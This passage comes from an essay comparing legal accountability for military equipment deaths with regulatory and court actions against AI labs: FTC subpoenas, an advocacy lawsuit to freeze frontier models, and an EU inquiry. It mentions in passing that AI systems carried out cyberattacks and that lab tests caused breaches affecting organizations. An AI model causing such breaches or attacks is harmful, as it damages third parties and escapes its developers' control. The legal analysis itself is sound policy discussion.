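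Civilians near a battlefield have even fewer options. In 1988 the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the US government and makers of the ship's Aegis air defense system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because the law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Courts have since disagreed about how far this exclusion protects contractors. The United States eventually compensated the families under a settlement negotiated with Iran.

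### The British families who could sue

Britain had its own bar on soldiers' claims until 1987. Relatives of soldiers who died in Snatch Land Rovers in Iraq later sued the Ministry of Defence, as did people affected by a friendly-fire attack on a British tank. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims before trial.

In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the European Convention on Human Rights had protected British soldiers while they served in Iraq. By 4–3, it also let claims proceed that the ministry had been negligent or had failed to protect soldiers' right to life. The majority held that immunity for combat decisions should be narrow and did not automatically cover earlier choices about equipment and training.

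The court did not find the ministry liable. It warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on the armed forces and expected claims about high-level policy or decisions in contact with the enemy to be difficult. The dissenters feared that lawsuits over procurement would lead courts to rule on matters they were poorly equipped to judge. Their concern has some merit, since a judge would have to decide whether the ministry should have taken money from something else to buy a better vehicle.

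In 2017, 12 years after one of the deaths, the ministry settled with the Snatch families, and the defence secretary apologized for delays in bringing in vehicles that could have saved lives. A 2021 law gives soldiers and their families at most six years to bring most such claims about overseas operations, though the period can start when they learn of the harm.

Nobody had signed a decision to keep using the Snatch against the new bombs, but the families could still sue the ministry itself. For American soldiers given a defective vest, the waivers identified the Marine officer responsible, but *Feres* would have blocked a claim against the government.

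### How far the actions against AI companies have got

The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had sent them subpoenas over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The FTC was still gathering evidence at that point.

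The commission has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case would compare what a company told people about its safety with what it did. Such a case may cover some risky decisions, but it would be harder to bring against a company that honestly described a dangerous release. The testimony could be useful even if no case is brought, because investigators can ask who allowed a test to continue and what that person knew.

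The most ambitious private action is a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco on November 12. The groups want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about human extinction. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

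The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can seek an order to stop a practice but not damages, and they must have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter the practice, which may help the groups. They will have a harder time persuading one judge to halt an industry over disasters that haven't happened. But if the suit survives an early motion to dismiss, the groups could demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

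The European Commission started its inquiry earlier. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the Commission asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. A formal investigation would not be a finding that either company broke the law.

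*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers the incidents. The companies can argue that these were tests, which the Act generally excludes. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case would be strongest if a company was already selling the model in Europe, or prepared to sell it there, and weakest if nobody intended to release the model, even if the damage was the same.

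### Do signatures and lawsuits trade off?

Soldiers and the public do not divide neatly into a group with a clear signer but little legal recourse and a group with plenty of recourse but no signer. American soldiers fit the first description fairly well, although they can sometimes sue a manufacturer and they receive benefits that a stranger injured in an AI-assisted attack would not. The description fits Britain less well, because the Snatch families had a right to sue and no signer.

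OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules identify who decides on releases, but outsiders usually lack a signed record showing who accepted the risk of a particular release and what that person knew.

The public's legal recourse is also limited. People who blame a chatbot for a death can sue its developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, did so in August 2025, accusing OpenAI and Altman personally of rushing GPT-4o to market. In the EU, a new liability law for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 will treat software as a product and won't require victims to prove negligence. But the victims of a biological attack would have to show that a model made a real difference to an attacker who may also have used textbooks, laboratory training and other companies' models. Even if they could prove it, the damage might cost far more than the developer could pay.

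Fear of lawsuits may also be one reason it is hard to find who signed for a model's remaining risk. A company lawyer would probably advise an executive not to write about a new model as frankly as the body armor waivers were written, because an injured person could use the document in court. *Feres* protects American officials from most such claims, which makes it easier for them to be frank but leaves soldiers with less legal recourse.

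Legislators could get some of the frankness without granting the immunity. SB 53 already exempts incident reports and risk summaries sent to the state from public records requests. Legislators could also require a short confidential statement for each release, naming the person who accepted the risk, the main hazards and the important tests that were unfinished. Victims could still sue, and a court could still order the company to produce the statement. The law could discourage vague statements by making it a separate violation to omit a known hazard.
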